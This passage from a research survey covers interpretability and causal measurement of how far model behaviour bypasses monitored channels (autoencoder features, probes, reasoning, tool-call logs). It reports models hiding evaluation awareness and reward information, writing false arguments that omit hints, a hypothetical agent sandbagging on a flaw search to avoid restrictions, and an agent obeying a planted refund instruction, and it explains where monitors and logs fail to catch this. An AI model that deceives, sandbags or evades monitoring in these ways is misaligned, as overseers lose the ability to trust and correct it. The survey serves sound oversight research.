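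A single dominant direction can also make an autoencoder's reported error misleadingly low. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders rebuild this direction almost exactly, so it contributes less than 0.3% of the total error. If the direction held 80% of the variance and the reported error were 10% of the total variance, the error on the remaining 20% would be 50%. Letting the direction skip the autoencoder reduced the error on the rest by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by no more than 4.9% in the other models.

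Another measure, closer to behavior, is how much worse the model predicts text when researchers replace the activations with their reconstruction, which drops the error term. Suppose the model's prediction loss is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the reconstruction, and 12.0 with the layer's activations set to zero. The "loss recovered" is then (12.0 − 2.2) / (12.0 − 2.0), or 98%. But zeroing a layer damages the model so much that even a mediocre reconstruction scores well. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead expressed the damage in terms of training compute. With the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature autoencoder in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

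Samuel Marks and colleagues came closer to measuring mediation in 2024 with sparse feature circuits, maps of the features that matter for one behavior, such as making a verb agree with its subject. They gave the error term its own nodes in the map and estimated its effect the same way they estimated a feature's. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, severely damaged performance. The error term probably carried part of the behavior, although some of the damage may have come from giving later layers activations unlike any that occurred in training.

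In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the autoencoder's error vector and over 90% of the variation in its size. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which adopts this test, suggests that much of the error consists of ordinary features the autoencoder has not learned. If so, larger or more specialized dictionaries should capture more of it. But Engels and colleagues also fitted the error with a curve that levels off above zero as dictionaries grow, and according to the survey, they did not resolve where that floor comes from. Overseers therefore can't assume that a big enough dictionary would remove the bypass.

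### Replacement and completeness scores

Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to trace how features produce a particular output. They use a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts what a layer computes instead of rebuilding its activations. The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and the errors. Two scores describe how much of the graph runs through features:

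- The completeness score is the share of the inputs to each node that come from features or prompt tokens, and not from errors. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.
- The replacement score is the share of complete paths from the prompt to the output, weighted by strength, that pass only through features.

The replacement score is stricter than completeness because it excludes any path that contains an error. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from features and 20% from errors, and each of those features gets 80% from the prompt and 20% from errors. Completeness is 0.80, but replacement is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. In one published graph for a small research model, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. With an older design that used a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was 0.78 and replacement was 0.37.

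The figures so far are fractions of very different things:

| Measure | Figure | Fraction of what |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by features | at least 65% | the variance of activations in a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Equivalent compute after reconstruction | about 10% | the compute used to train GPT-4 |
| Error that is linearly predictable | about half | the error vector of a sparse autoencoder |
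| Completeness score | 0.80 | inputs to the nodes of one attribution graph |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | paths from prompt to output in the same graph |

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* warns that unexplained variance and one minus the replacement score are not interchangeable. Neither measures the share of behavior that bypasses the channels overseers watch. A replacement score of 0.61 means that 39% of the weighted paths touch an error node, but the score counts paths that raise the output the same as paths that lower it, and the graph does not compare two versions of a prompt.

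It also takes the model's attention patterns as given, which matters for the hint experiments because most of them use multiple-choice questions. When asked whether the Second World War ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the prompt but left out how the model had recognized 1945 as the right year. A graph could therefore have a high replacement score and still omit the step where a professor's note affected the answer.

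Coverage can be worst on unusual inputs. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, and researchers could not trace where the model's refusal came from. People also read a trimmed version of the graph. In one case, the default setting cut a version with 236 nodes to 55 and lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70.

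### Readable is not the same as used

Overseers can train a probe to detect a particular property, using activations from labeled examples. Researchers usually score a probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.0.

A high AUC doesn't show that the probe's target is a mediator. As *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains, a probe tests whether the activations represent some information, whether or not the model uses it. A model that has just read the professor's note almost certainly represents the professor's preference for B. A probe could detect this nearly every time, even if the note had no effect on the answer.

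In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which tests whether a model uses a property that a probe can read. They train a linear probe for the property, delete the direction it uses from the activations, and train a new probe on what remains. They repeat this until no linear probe does better than chance, then run the rest of the model on the altered activations. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions. If the model's predictions get worse by more than they do in the control, the model was probably using the property. In tests on BERT, an early language model, how easily a probe could read a grammatical property did not predict how much the model's predictions depended on it.

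Removing a property can also delete other information that lies along the same directions, or leave the property in a form that linear probes can't find. Removal tests only whether the property affects the answer, just as editing the reasoning tests only whether the reasoning does. Measuring how much of the note's effect passes through the property therefore still requires a swap like the one Vig and colleagues made.

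A probe used as an alarm doesn't always need to read a feature that the bad behavior depends on, because a reliable by-product of the behavior is enough. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes for deception on Llama-3.3-70B in 2025 and reported AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary chat responses raised a false alarm, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. These figures do not show whether the model's deception depended on the direction the probe read. If it did not, further training could remove the signal and leave the deception in place.

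### The same features with and without reasoning

A September 2026 study tested whether features that appear both when a model reasons and when it answers directly are ones it uses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, had five models answer questions once after written reasoning and once without it, and kept the questions on which the two answers agreed. They used one sparse autoencoder for both runs, found the features active at the answer position in both, and subtracted those features. The table shows how far the probability of the model's answer fell on logic questions (LogiQA) and easy science questions (ARC-Easy):

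| Model | LogiQA, after reasoning | LogiQA, direct | ARC-Easy, after reasoning | ARC-Easy, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The shared features mattered about equally in both kinds of run. "Direct" here means answering without reasoning, not the direct effect in mediation analysis. The 0.72 and 0.67 come from separate runs and are not parts of one total, so they cannot be used to calculate the share of behavior that bypasses the channels overseers watch.

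The study does support the distinction between features that can be read and features the model uses. Examples with above-median overlap between the two runs' features were only 8% more likely than average to show an above-median causal effect. For Qwen3-8B on the logic questions, removing the shared features after reasoning lowered the answer's probability by 0.72, while removing the same number of other features lowered it by 0.07 to 0.11. However, removing the most strongly active features lowered it by 0.74, so the shared features may matter largely because they are strongly active.

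In another test, Wang and colleagues kept only the shared features in the direct run and discarded everything else at that layer and position, including the error term. On average this recovered 105% of the answer's probability, measured from a baseline with the activation set to zero, while random feature sets of the same size recovered 45%. The error term was evidently unnecessary at that layer and position for these questions. The result doesn't cover the whole network, because later layers could still use unaltered activations at other tokens, but it shows that a sizable reconstruction error doesn't necessarily mean a large bypass.

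Some of the features that mattered had no counterpart in the written reasoning. For a question about the decline of Chinese folk art, the shared features in Gemma-2-9B included one that researchers' software labeled as exam-style text and Chinese-to-English translation. The written reasoning was about the folk art and contained nothing about exams or translation.

### Decisions that probes can read before the reasoning starts

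*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested whether probes could predict a model's answer before it wrote any reasoning, using five small models and four kinds of question. Successful prediction might suggest that the reasoning is for show. On questions about anachronisms and social situations, the probes had AUCs of 0.988 or higher. On logical deduction, their AUCs ranged from 0.688 to 0.878. Written reasoning also improved the models' accuracy most on logical deduction, so the models apparently worked out much of the answer while writing.

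Even an AUC of 1.000 doesn't show that the answer bypasses the text, because a model that leans toward B at the start may still base its final answer on the argument it then writes. The probe might also be detecting something in the question that makes one answer likely, before the model has chosen an answer.

Steering gives better evidence because it changes the activations and tests the effect. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would call a tool, in some cases before it produced any reasoning tokens. Pushing the activations along the decision direction reversed the behavior in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The reasoning often rationalized the new decision instead of resisting it. The direction therefore influenced behavior, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect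 bypassed the written reasoning, because it didn't hold that reasoning fixed during steering.

A probe can also pick up the wrong target once the model has begun reasoning. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examined passages where a model mentions a wrong candidate before giving the correct final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, probes predicted the next candidate the model would mention with a score of 0.966, against a baseline of 0.234. They predicted the final answer with a score of 0.221, barely above its baseline of 0.186. Without comparing the two targets, an overseer could mistake a prediction of the next few words for evidence of a settled decision. In another setting, probes predicted the final answer better than the next candidate, but the model, task, positions and type of probe also differed, so the cause is unclear.

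### Suspicion of being tested

The most practical use of internal readings so far concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could pass a safety evaluation and act differently in use. Evaluators usually look for statements of suspicion in the model's written reasoning, but these are becoming less informative. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites AISI's comparison of two Claude models. When asked afterward, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and the later Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the rate of unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

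Probes can often separate test prompts from ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports AUCs above 0.7 at the best layer for every model it examined. But test questions and everyday requests differ in style, and a probe might detect the style even if the model infers nothing from it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders. One copy of a model turns an activation into a short text, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate rebuilding. The texts captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, so this channel has an error term too. The researchers generated texts for 50 random tokens in each transcript of Claude Opus 4.6 and flagged the transcript if any text referred to being tested. More than 5% of transcripts were flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven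 of those ten the model itself never mentioned a test.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the rate was 16% on a test of destructive coding, with no mention in the written text. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary use of Claude. Two of 50 internal coding sessions were flagged, both conversations about designing evaluations. That suggests a false-positive rate of around 4%, though with only 50 sessions the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%.

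These percentages depend heavily on the rule for flagging. If the method wrongly flagged just one token in a thousand, and those errors were independent, sampling 50 tokens would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake. The method can also miss awareness that the model states openly. On a blackmail test, the internal measure was lower than the rate of open statements, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens seldom fell near those statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested. The measure rose when they steered the model toward evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. After they made the prompts more realistic, it was equal or lower on all eleven evaluations.

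The texts can be wrong, sometimes describing details that appear nowhere in the prompt, so they are most useful when another method confirms them. For example, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the experimenters had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The texts suggested that the model had already worked out 491 and was relying on that number, and an attribution graph supported this.

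Another experiment tested whether the model used what the texts described. A hidden instruction indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text for one token, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than after random steering of the same kind. It was therefore using reward information that was readable in its activations but missing from its written output.

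Detecting awareness in a single transcript is harder than comparing averages, partly because nobody can observe the true answer. Donnelly and colleagues built a test case by training Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its response whenever it recognized an evaluation, while leaving both the symbol and the suspicion out of its reasoning. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated cut the symbol's rate to below 1%. They then tried to predict the symbol from activations with three kinds of detector:

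| Detector | Best median AUC over four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.661 |
| Jacobian lens, which translates activations into likely words | 0.717 |
| Activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about activations | 0.632 |

None was reliable. If the detector's scores followed bell curves of equal width with and without the symbol, a detector with an AUC of 0.717 would catch about 6.5% of cases at a 1% false-positive rate. Results also varied by benchmark: the best lens reading scored 0.821 on ordinary user conversations but 0.516, close to guessing, on prompts designed to trigger suspicion. One probe scored 0.931 on a reasoning benchmark, but this is weak evidence that the probe works, because the first word of each prompt predicted the symbol with a score of 0.973.

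The researchers fitted the detectors to the original model and applied them to the retrained one, which made the test harder for the detectors. The test was also narrow, because the symbol mostly tracked exam-like formats rather than signs that a request was a trap, and awareness of traps matters most in safety tests. Natural language autoencoders were not among the detectors, so the results don't contradict the findings on Opus 4.6. They do, however, make it risky to treat a probe's failure to detect test awareness as evidence that the model has none.

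### When other components make up for a removed one

Experiments that remove a feature face a further problem, because the rest of the network can compensate. Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind named this the Hydra effect in 2023. When they disabled one attention layer in a language model, a later layer often increased its own contribution to the same answer. Other late layers that normally suppressed the leading answer did so less. Removing the layer therefore reduced the output by less than the layer had directly contributed.

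Suppose overseers watch a feature for appeals to authority, and an experimenter measures the log-odds of B with and without the professor's note:

| | Feature at its plain value | Feature at its hinted value |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| Hinted prompt | 0.8 | 2.0 |

The note raises the log-odds by 4.0 in total. In normal use, the feature contributes 3.0 of this and other routes contribute 1.0. When the experimenter keeps the feature at its plain value despite the note, its 3.0 disappears, but a backup component adds 1.8. The log-odds therefore fall only from 2.0 to 0.8, and the feature appears to contribute just 1.2. If the experimenter also froze the backup, the log-odds would fall to −1.0, a drop equal to the feature's full contribution of 3.0.

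Because of this redundancy, NDE/TE is 2.8/4.0, or 70%, while 1 − NIE/TE is only 1.0/4.0, or 25%. The feature carries most of the note's influence when nobody interferes with it, but a developer who suppresses it to stop the model from deferring to professors would remove only 30% of the note's effect. If the backup has no label, much of the remaining influence would then run through a part of the network that nobody is watching.

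## How is the effect divided when an agent acts over many steps?

An influence can reach the outcome by many more routes when an agent acts over many steps than when a model gives a single answer. The agent's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and stored files form a chain of mediators, and each can pass on part of the effect of an influence such as the professor's note.

### The graph of a three-step task

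Suppose an agent has to answer the question about Pope Urban II. It runs a search, opens one of the sources and submits an answer. The prompt includes the note saying that a professor favors B. The causal graph has these arrows:

| Node | Arrows into it come from |
|---|---|
| First reasoning | the note |
| Search call | the note, the first reasoning |
| Search results | the search call |
| Second reasoning | the note, everything in step 1 |
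| Call to open a source | the note, everything in step 1, the second reasoning |
| Text of the source | the call to open it |
| Third reasoning | the note, everything in steps 1 and 2 |
| Submitted answer | the note, everything in steps 1 and 2, the third reasoning |

With one mediator, there were two paths from the note to the answer. Here there are 72. Nine of them avoid all the written reasoning, and eight avoid both tool calls that come before the answer. If the search call also saved a file that affected what the second call returned, there would be four more paths. Some software removes paths by deleting old reasoning. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) notes that the standard chat format for the Qwen3 models drops earlier reasoning from the prompt at each new turn. Doing that here would leave 50 paths.

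Counting the paths doesn't measure their strength, and measuring 72 effects separately would explain little. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) divide an action's effect into a part that passes through later decisions and a part that passes through changes in the environment. In one simulation, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the assistant at step 10, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. The pair's later decisions account for 37.4 percentage points of that increase (45.6% of the effect), and the patient's changed condition accounts for 44.6 points (54.4%). The two parts add up to the total because the second is calculated for the reverse change, as in Pearl's formula for the total effect. Both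 depend on an assumption about how chance events in the actual run correspond to those in the imagined one, which the record of the run can't confirm.

For a software agent, the environment includes the files it has already changed. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents try to fix a series of bugs. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each task started from a correct copy of the code, but 36.5% when it started from the code as earlier work had left it. When earlier work causes a failure, an overseer who reads only the reasoning for the current bug could easily miss the cause.

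### Changing one step and pinning the rest

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that reads a message containing a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent decides on the refund one step before the call that issues it, though the call looks like the cause. Shah's method measures the total effect of a step by having the agent make that step's decision again and continue to the end, many times, to see how the outcomes change. Shah left the direct effect for later work.

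Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, adds the direct effect and tests it on an artificial chain of four steps, each with a value of 0 or 1:

- An idle step is a coin flip that affects nothing.
- A retrieval is also a coin flip.
- A second idle step is another coin flip that affects nothing.
- A tool call copies the retrieval's value with probability 0.9 and takes the opposite value otherwise.

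The outcome is 0.5 × retrieval + 0.5 × tool call. In the run that Mahale analyzes, both are 1, so the outcome is 1. The experimenter then repeats the retrieval, which is equally likely to come out as 1 or 0.

For the total effect, the tool call depends on the new retrieval but uses the same random number as before, so it copies the retrieval again. The outcome is 0 whenever the retrieval is 0, and its average is 0.5, so the total effect is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

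To measure the direct effect, the experimenter holds the tool call at 1, its value in the original run. The outcome is then 0.5 whenever the retrieval is 0, and the average is 0.75. The direct effect is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25.

The mediated part is the remainder, −0.5 − (−0.25) = −0.25. Half the effect therefore passes through the tool call, which is correct because the tool call contributes half of the outcome.

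The figure of one half applies only to runs in which the tool call copied the retrieval. In about one run in ten, the tool call takes the opposite value, and the outcome is 0.5 whatever the retrieval is. The total effect is then zero, although the direct effect still has a size of 0.25. Averaged over all runs in which the retrieval was originally 1, the total effect is −0.45 and the direct effect is −0.25, so the mediated share is 44%. A total effect of zero in a single run therefore doesn't show that a step did nothing.

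### Why the remainder cannot confirm itself

Mahale calculates the mediated effect by subtracting the direct effect from the total, so the two parts always add up to the total, even if both measurements are wrong. An earlier version of the paper reported that the sum was accurate to within 5.55 × 10⁻¹⁷, but Mahale removed that figure because the check tested only the computer's arithmetic. The comparison with the hand-calculated value of one half did test the measurement, but the same test can't be done on a real agent because nobody knows the correct value.

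Subtraction also hides interactions. Suppose the outcome were 1 only if the retrieval and the tool call were both 1. Changing the retrieval to 0 would make the outcome 0 even with the tool call pinned, so the direct effect would equal the total effect, leaving a remainder of zero. But changing only the tool call would also make the outcome 0. An experimenter can detect the interaction with one more run, which keeps the original retrieval but gives the tool call the value it would have had if the retrieval had changed. This measures the natural indirect effect, which differs from the remainder by the interaction.

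Pinning can also create situations that the agent would rarely produce. In the artificial chain, pinning can put a tool call of 1 after a retrieval of 0, which the agent would do only 10% of the time. Pinning might make a real agent submit B after opening a source that clearly supports A. Mahale recommends reporting how plausible the pinned actions are in the runs where the repeated step changed, because including the unchanged runs brings the average to 50% no matter how reliable the tool call is. Pakhomov and Nijkamp raise a similar concern about experiments that correct an error in an agent's history but leave the files that the error damaged.

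### Keeping the random numbers the same

Random choices make it hard to compare two runs of an agent. When the experimenter repeats the first idle step in Mahale's chain and runs every later step with new random numbers, the retrieval and the tool call also change. The average outcome drops from 1 to 0.5, so a step that affects nothing appears to have an effect of −0.5, the same as the retrieval's. If the later steps reuse the original random numbers, they repeat their earlier choices, and the idle step's effect is exactly zero.

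Shah lets the random numbers vary and selects the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero. In 60 runs of the chain, this rule always selected the tool call. With shared random numbers, the retrieval had the largest total effect in 52 of those runs. Mahale considers both answers defensible, because the outcome became settled at the tool call, but the retrieval was the step whose own action made the difference.

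This problem comes from explaining a single run. To measure an average effect over many tasks, an experimenter could force the retrieval to be 1 in half the runs and 0 in the other half, with new random numbers throughout. In the artificial chain, the average outcomes would be 0.95 and 0.05. Forcing an idle step to 1 or 0 in the same way would not change the average outcome.

Sharing random numbers is harder with a language model. To pick a token, the software can divide the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability, then take the token whose segment contains a randomly drawn point. A small change in the prompt shifts the segments, so the same point can select a different token. Mahale calculated how often two runs would agree if 18% of the probability had moved to other tokens. With a vocabulary of 32 tokens, they agreed 41% of the time in one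 example. With 100,000 tokens, agreement was as low as 0.4%. Maximal coupling, a method that uses both sets of probabilities, raised agreement to 82% for every vocabulary size. These calculations used artificial probabilities, and Mahale has not yet tested the method on a language model.

The rest of the system has to be repeatable too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each snapshot and continued with a fixed sequence of actions. With a 5% failure rate, 9 of 24 restored runs differed from the original. With a 20% rate, 20 of 24 did. The runs differed because the snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed all the differences. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, and the final scores were the same throughout, so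 comparing only the copies or only the scores would not have revealed the fault.

Commercial services add another source of variation, because how a server processes a request can depend on which other requests it handles at the same time. Mahale cites a test in which one prompt, run 1,000 times with the randomness setting at zero, produced 80 different texts. Effects smaller than this background variation can't be measured reliably.

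### Path-specific effects

An overseer may want to know how much of the note's influence took a particular route, such as from the search to the choice of source and then to the answer. Statisticians call this a path-specific effect. With the search and the source as the only two mediators, there are four paths:

1. note → answer
2. note → search → answer
3. note → source → answer
4. note → search → source → answer

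*Identification, Estimation, and Inference for Sequential Causally Ordered Mediation Pathways* (Kundu, Chen and Song, 2026) writes out the same four effects for a medical case, in which a mother's exposure to lead may affect her child's body mass index through birth weight and then through fats in the blood. According to *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026), researchers can estimate paths 1 and 3 under standard assumptions but generally can't separate paths 2 and 4. The search is called a recanting witness because, to isolate path 4, it would have to take its hinted value when it affects the source and its plain value when it affects the answer directly.

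Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, proved that even a complete set of experiments can't solve this in general. Their proof compares two models that look identical in every experiment. Applied to the search, it assumes three equally common kinds of case and two possible searches, 0 and 1. The table shows the search without the note, followed by the search with it:

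| Kind of case | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0, then 1 | 1, then 1 |
| Second | 1, then 0 | 1, then 0 |
| Third | 1, then 0 | 0, then 0 |

In both models, the search is 1 in two-thirds of runs without the note and one-third of runs with it. Experiments reveal these proportions, but not what a given run's search would have been under the other condition. Suppose the source always copies the search, and the answer is B if the search or the source is 1 or if a fair coin lands heads. The note's total effect on the probability of B is then −1/6 in both models, but the effect along path 4 is 1/6 in the first model and zero in the second.

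This is less of an obstacle with a language model. If the model always picks the most probable token and the tools always return the same results, each prompt leads to exactly one search. The experimenter can record the search with and without the note, then use one version for the source and the other for the answer. But if the software samples tokens at random, the path shares can depend on how the experimenter pairs the two sets of searches.

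Overseers run into this problem when they read only part of the transcript. Suppose they log tool calls but not reasoning. The first reasoning text influences the search call, and if it stays in the prompt, it also influences the final answer by routes that avoid the calls. This makes the reasoning text a recanting witness for the share of the effect that bypasses the log. Overseers who read the whole transcript can avoid the problem by holding all of it fixed at once, so that the only bypass left is the arrow from the note to the final action.

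### Does written reasoning determine tool use?

In one setting, it almost completely does. Mouseli and Moayedi (October 2026) built a small file system in which an agent had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. They wrote two versions of each history that differed only in whether a particular file was locked, had the model reason about each version, and then swapped the reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, the table shows in how many of 114 pairs the agent moved the file:

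| | Reasoning written for the locked version | Reasoning written for the unlocked version |
|---|---|---|
| History says the file is locked | 0 | 43 |
| History says the file is unlocked | at most 2 | 45 |

The total effect is 45 pairs, and at most about 4% of it bypasses the reasoning under either definition of the share. The Qwen3.5-9B agent moved the file in 41 of 104 pairs when both the history and the reasoning treated it as unlocked, and in 41 when only the reasoning did.

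These low figures may not apply to a professor's note. The agent is supposed to use the fact about the lock, so it has good reason to write it down. The reasoning also usually includes the decision about what to do next, so swapping it replaces that decision along with the argument. When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the statements about the lock, the agent's choice changed in just one pair. The agent seems to have followed the plan in the text rather than the stated fact, so the bypass share of the argument alone could be much higher than 4%.

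In a harder version, an event reversed the lock without announcing its new state, so the agent had to work it out. Qwen3-8B again followed the reasoning it was given. For Qwen3.5-9B, the lock state made a net difference of 5 moves in 303 pairs, too few to calculate a meaningful share.

Old notes can also influence later actions. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B's notes correctly described a file as unlocked, but an event then locked it. When the model next acted, without new reasoning, it moved the file in 31 of 75 cases with the notes in the prompt and in 10 with the notes removed. An overseer who read only the latest step would miss the influence of the earlier notes.

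Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, interrupted a model's reasoning at many points as it moved through a maze and made it choose a direction immediately. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions where the reasoning explicitly committed to a move, the preference had almost always settled before that commitment, by a median of 523 tokens. These decisions differ from those that probes can read before any reasoning, because the first half of the reasoning may have produced the preference. The model's forced moves also followed reasoning copied from other decisions, which supports this explanation.

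Other studies compare what an agent says it will do with what it does. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had models play poker and state each decision before acting. When a program inferred the decision from phrases in the reasoning, the inferred decision differed from the action in 22–26% of cases. When the models stated the decision in a fixed format, the mismatch fell to 0.7–1.8%. Most of the apparent inconsistency came from reasoning that mentioned several options, such as "I could call here, but raising is stronger".

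The larger gap was between the reasoning and the stated decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes estimated its chances reasonably well, stated the correct rule for using them, and then announced a decision that broke the rule. In 99.5% of the 218 such cases, the decision was more cautious than the rule required. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut the rate of these errors from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. A general leaning toward caution evidently affected the decisions alongside the stated rule. Wang did not swap or edit the reasoning, though, so the near-perfect match between stated decision and action doesn't show that the stated decision caused the action.

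*Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents*, a study from the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, keeps the evidence fixed and compares how well it supports an agent's final answer with the original written reasoning, edited reasoning, and no reasoning. Like other edits to the reasoning, this tests only the causal link from reasoning to answer and does not measure the bypass share.

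### What a log of tool calls captures

An agent can affect files, accounts and other computers almost only through tool calls, so very little of its external effect can bypass a complete log of those calls. The exceptions are mostly gaps in the log, such as an entry that records that a script ran but not its contents. If the outcome is the state of the files at the end of a task, repeating the same calls under the same conditions produces the same outcome, whatever led the agent to make them. The bypass share would therefore be close to zero whether or not the agent is trustworthy.

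In Shah's example, the log would record the refund but not necessarily the decision to obey the planted instruction. Investigators need more than a list of calls to find the cause by rerunning the agent. Mahale's proposed standard includes the order and content of every step, the source of each random number, the software versions, and the external data each tool read. Recording the source of the random numbers takes almost no effort if developers plan for it, but they can't add it afterward. The European Union's AI Act will require logs for high-risk uses such as credit scoring from December 2027. Mahale reads the Act as setting no minimum contents for these logs, except for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data.

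A log also has no entry for what the agent chose not to do. Suppose an agent searching a program for security flaws could find seven, but stops at four because it expects a high score to bring new restrictions. Every call in its log is legitimate, and all four reported flaws are real. A less capable agent that could find only four might leave the same log. The agent's reason for holding back affected the outcome entirely through the logged calls, so the bypass share is zero, even though its effect was to leave calls out. Overseers could detect the holding back by comparing the log with one from the same agent when it has no reason to hold back.

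Missing tool calls often have innocent explanations. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested models on tasks that always required an external tool. A version of Qwen3-235B without extended reasoning often judged correctly that it needed the tool but then didn't call it. This error was 42.58 percentage points more common than the opposite one, calling the tool after judging that it wasn't needed. In the reasoning version, the difference was only 1.96 points.

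## When influence does pass through a channel, does the monitor detect it?

An influence can pass through a model's written reasoning in words that no reader would connect with it. For example, the loan officer's recommendations mostly followed its reasoning, but the reasoning never gave nationality as a reason. A low bypass share shows that the text carries the influence, but a monitor reading the text may still fail to recognize it.

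Suppose an agent commits 100 harmful acts, and in 30 of them nothing in the reasoning reveals the harm. The monitor recognizes 80% of the other 70, so it catches 56 acts and misses 44. A better monitor could catch at most 14 of those 44. Raising the recognition rate from 80% to 95% would bring the total caught to about 67, while halving the number of acts that leave no trace in the reasoning would bring it to 68 with the same monitor. A published detection rate of 56% doesn't show whether more acts were missed because the reasoning held no trace of the harm or because the monitor failed to recognize it.

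Only some of the 30 acts that leave no trace are cases of bypass. The influence might have bypassed the reasoning in 10 of them and passed through ordinary-looking text in the other 20. Even a perfect measurement of the bypass share would count only those 10.

### How often does the reasoning mention the hint?

Verbalization tests measure how often a model's written reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues established the method in 2023, using hints such as solved examples whose correct answer was always option A. They concluded that chains of thought are systematically unfaithful. The models they tested are now of historical interest, but most later tests follow the same design.

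In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, mentioned the hints they were given. Some hints were neutral, such as a professor's opinion or metadata containing the answer. Others were more troubling, such as a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorized access to a system, followed by the answer. Across all hint types, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average and R1 in 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

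The texts that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space. Training Claude on hard math and coding problems made it mention the hint more often at first, but the rate leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to choose those answers on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Often they wrote a false argument for the wrong answer instead.

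We can't infer much from these rates about long harmful plans. Copying a hinted answer takes almost no computation, so the model doesn't need to write anything about it, and Anthropic acknowledges that its questions weren't hard enough to require written reasoning.

Newer models still omit hints. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, the three small models failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the answers it had changed, for every dataset and hint type. For the larger models, the lowest omission rate was 65%. *MonitorBench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader test, with 1,514 cases across 19 tasks. Models revealed the deciding factor more often when the task required them to reason through it, and more capable models tended to reveal it less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6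 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

### Is an omission only incompleteness?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava treat many such omissions as incompleteness rather than unfaithfulness. They reason that if the model omits the hint only because it can't write everything down, some of its other attempts at the same question should mention the hint.

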